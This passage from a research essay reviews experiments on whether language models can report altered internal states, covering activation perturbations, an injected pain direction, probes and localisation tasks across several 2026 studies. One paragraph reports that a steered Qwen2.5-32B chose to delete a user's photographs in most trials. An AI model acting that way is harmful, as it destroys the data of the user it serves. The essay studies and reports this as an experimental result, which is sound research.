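In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave each model questions from standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge and altered part of its computation as it processed them, for example by zeroing, scaling or replacing activations. He then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. He combined sham runs, random perturbations and a text-only observer in this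 one study.

No model's answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance. In the largest set, 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates of yes answers in altered and sham runs, so the two rates differed by about 0.14 percentage points. Ferrara used an equivalence test to put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

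The tight limit comes from only two of the eight models, and their answers hardly varied. On essentially every trial, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change. In a smaller set of runs, Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, and more trials only make the 0.5 look more precise. The same problem arises when a model rates its happiness 7 after every conversation.

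As with happiness ratings, a finer measure revealed more. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence that nothing had changed averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval from 0.572 to 0.723). Ferrara noticed this result because it was the largest of eight, so it may be somewhat inflated. The comparison with sham runs also doesn't show whether the model was reporting on its state or had just become less certain, as in the essay's explanation of the yes answers.

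Ferrara checked in two ways whether the failure was in the models or in his method. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy, and one on Mistral-7B's did so with 75.0%. He refitted each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and 95% of these refits scored 62.5% or lower. In later layers, closer to the answer, the probes trained on the correct labels made no errors on 48 test cases. He also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations. It answered correctly on all 100 altered trials, which used directions it had not seen in training, and on all 100 sham trials.

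These checks show that the activations contained the information and that the scoring would have registered a correct report. Both the probe and the trained model learned from labelled examples, so the checks don't show that the original models had an ability they weren't using.

The random perturbations were less well controlled than the study's design suggests. Ferrara matched their impact to that of the targeted alteration within about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B they disrupted the output about 40% more. For the other six models he fixed only their length. In seven of the eight models, reports of a change were more common after random perturbations than after targeted ones, which suggests that the models responded to disturbance in general.

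### An injected pain state

Ferrara's earlier alterations had no meaning that a model could be expected to name. His follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. He also ran both Qwen models with adapters (small sets of added weights) that reduce their trained tendency to deny having feelings.

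The model read one of 120 neutral tasks and answered it while Ferrara added the pain direction to its activations. He then asked the model what had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as the possible answers. In one version, the activations for the earlier conversation still contained the pain direction when the model answered this question. In the text-only version, the model saw the same conversation, including its own altered words, without the added direction. The difference between the two answers shows what the state contributed beyond the text.

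Changing the internal state contributed almost nothing to whether the models named pain. Llama named it in 4 of 1,440 trials. All 4 were among the 120 trials that used one wording and the highest strength, and the text-only version named pain in 3 of the corresponding 120. In 8 of those 120 trials, Llama reported a change without naming pain, while the text-only version reported no change. The 7B Qwen model never named pain, and neither did the 32B model in 2,880 trials with and without its adapter.

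The injected state changed the model's choices and could be detected in its activations. When Qwen2.5-32B was offered one button that deleted the user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under the sadness direction and 0% without an added direction. A probe at the point where the model started its report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text-only runs. After training on 80 tasks, the 7B, 8B and 32B models named the injected state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. The training conversations were identical for every state, so the models could not have learned this from the words.

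That training did not give the smaller models a general ability to report. Ferrara trained them on six directions and tested them on five others, and correct answers fell to between 0% and 6% when the models were asked the question used in training. Qwen2.5-7B labelled every case of sadness as pain, the closest direction it had learned.

Ferrara asked after the direct effect on the model had stopped, which is open to reasonable objection, so he repeated the test with the direction active through the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%. But when Ferrara asked the steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it named pain in 38.3% of those judgements. The direction was affecting whatever Llama wrote about emotion,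 so the 37.8% is not evidence that Llama was reporting its own state.

Only Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter named pain significantly more often in its self-reports than in its judgements of the passage. The difference was 2.2 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 3.9). This result needs replication because it was one of ten such comparisons and Ferrara did not correct for their number. In 6 of 20 comparisons for sadness and fear, models named the emotion more often in self-reports. For example, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of its self-reports and 7.5% of its judgements of the passage. In two other comparisons, models named the emotion less often in self-reports.

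The direction may also be misnamed. While it was active, Llama's free completions contained no words for physical pain, but many like "guilty" and "worthless". If the state is closer to self-reproach than to pain, a model that didn't choose "pain" was not necessarily wrong. But this can't explain the whole result, because when the direction was no longer active during the question, the models without adapters almost always answered that nothing had changed. Under one wording, the Qwen models with adapters often reported a pattern with no emotional character, but they did so in sham runs too. At the higher strength, with the direction still active, 69% of Qwen2.5-7B's reports read as sadness, but so did 77% of its judgements of the neutral passage. Still, because the name is in doubt, the study is better evidence of a failure to report a state that affects behaviour than of a failure to report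 pain.

### Saying where the change was

Models do much better when they only have to say which part of the text an injection affected. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none", and the researchers read its choice from the logits before it had written anything. A general push towards answering yes can't help the model pick the right label.

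Averaged over different kinds of labels, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 44% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B on 54% and Gemma-3-12B on 66%. Guessing among ten positions would give 10%, and random directions of the same length gave less than that. False alarms were common for some labels. For example, with shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered trials. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the averages don't apply to concepts in general.

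To find the attention heads responsible, they then copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the second word's position. When they restored the gate heads' unaltered outputs, the model reported a position less often, even if the router heads still carried the location.

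This is an example of a model that contains the right information and still answers "none". A similar gate might explain why Ferrara's models did not report states that his probes could read. But nobody has shown that the gate for this task also controls reports of pain. The circuit that Zou and colleagues found also selects a position in the text, not the name of a state.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, traced how this ability develops during training. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published its weights from many stages of training. They injected a vector into the model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. When the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time after 8.4 billion tokens of training,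 while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

Even before any training, when the weights were random, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. A probe can therefore detect a strong injection in a network that has learned nothing, and a model may have to learn separately how to report the injection in words. This makes high probe accuracy weak evidence that a model is able to report what the probe detects.

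The model's accuracy depended heavily on which layer received the injection. The 89.6% came from injecting at the first layer, while injecting at layer 6 with the same relative strength gave 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after trying many others, partly because the final model answered best there. A large change at the first layer nearly replaces the information the rest of the network receives about the words, so detecting it may be more like noticing a garbled sentence than examining a thought.

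### Comparing the studies

The results look contradictory if every study is testing one ability called introspection, but the tasks were quite different.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What the model had to report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Added a concept vector | That a thought was present, and which | About 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 405B | Added a concept vector | The same, scored separately | Detection up to 54%, naming up to 14% |
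| Ferrara | Eight models, 0.5B to 15B | Zeroed, scaled or replaced activations | Whether anything had changed | AUROC about 0.50 |
| Ferrara | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and 32B | Added a pain direction | Which of five options applied | Pain no more often than controls, with one small exception |
| Zou and colleagues | Three models, 4B to 12B | Added a concept vector at one word | Which of ten words, or none | 44% to 66% |
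| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B | Added a vector to one sentence | Which of nine sentences | 38% or 90%, depending on the layer |

Model size alone can't explain the pattern, since Qwen3-4B located over half of the injections while Qwen2.5-32B named pain in less than 4% of its reports, even with a strong pain direction still active. Llama-3.1-8B allows a closer comparison because it appears in three of the studies. It located 44% of the injected concepts, but its reports of general alterations were at chance, and it never named pain clearly more often than in the controls. This is probably because a model can find one altered word among ten by making comparisons within the prompt, but needs some standard for what its processing is normally like to tell whether anything has changed when the alteration affects the whole conversation.

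The 20% result for Claude and the smaller models' failures may also both be real. Ferrara didn't test Claude, and Lindsey's trials didn't include an impact-matched perturbation or ask the steered model about someone else's text. A direct comparison would inject the same vectors into the same models, ask each question about them, and use the same controls throughout.

### From injected states to natural ones

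Suppose a researcher adds a happiness direction and the model's happiness rating rises, as Martorell and Bianchi found for most of the probes in their April version. The state has affected the rating, but the rating may still not track the model's happiness in ordinary conversations.

The first problem is that an injection can be much larger than the natural variation in the state. Suppose the happiness score normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and each unit raises the rating by 0.1 points. An injection of 10 units then raises the rating by a full point, which a small experiment can easily detect. In ordinary conversations, the score moves the rating by only about 0.1 points. If the user's words move the rating with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of the score, the correlation between score and rating is about 0.10, and a study of 40 conversations would fail to detect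 it more than nine times in ten. Researchers should therefore report injection sizes in standard deviations of the natural probe score and include doses within the natural range.

An injection can also change the rating for reasons unrelated to self-report. A happiness direction may make high numbers more likely because they often accompany happy text, much as stimulating the idea of love makes a model output "love". Ferrara's control for this would also work for ratings. The researcher has the steered model rate how happy a stranger sounds in a neutral passage, and counts only how much more its rating of itself rises than its rating of the stranger.

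Conversely, a model could fail to report an injected state and still report the natural one. A natural state probably involves many coordinated changes across layers, and a single added direction may reproduce only some of them. Lindsey cautions that injection puts models in a situation unlike any they face in training or use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions.

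Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a natural self-judgement. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's judgement depended partly on its earlier activations. But the evidence still relies on an injected vector, because without the injection the model could have called "bread" an accident just because the word didn't fit the text.

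A more natural intervention would use differences that arise without steering. The researcher could record activations in two ordinary conversations with different probe scores, copy the difference in activations into a third conversation at the point where the report begins, and see whether the rating changes. Ferrara proposes a similar transfer, from steered runs into unsteered reports, for the pain state he studies. If the rating changes by about as much as the natural relation between scores and ratings predicts, the correlation and the intervention support each other. If it doesn't change, the natural correlation probably comes from something else, such as the text, unless the copied difference left out the part of the state that the model uses for its report.
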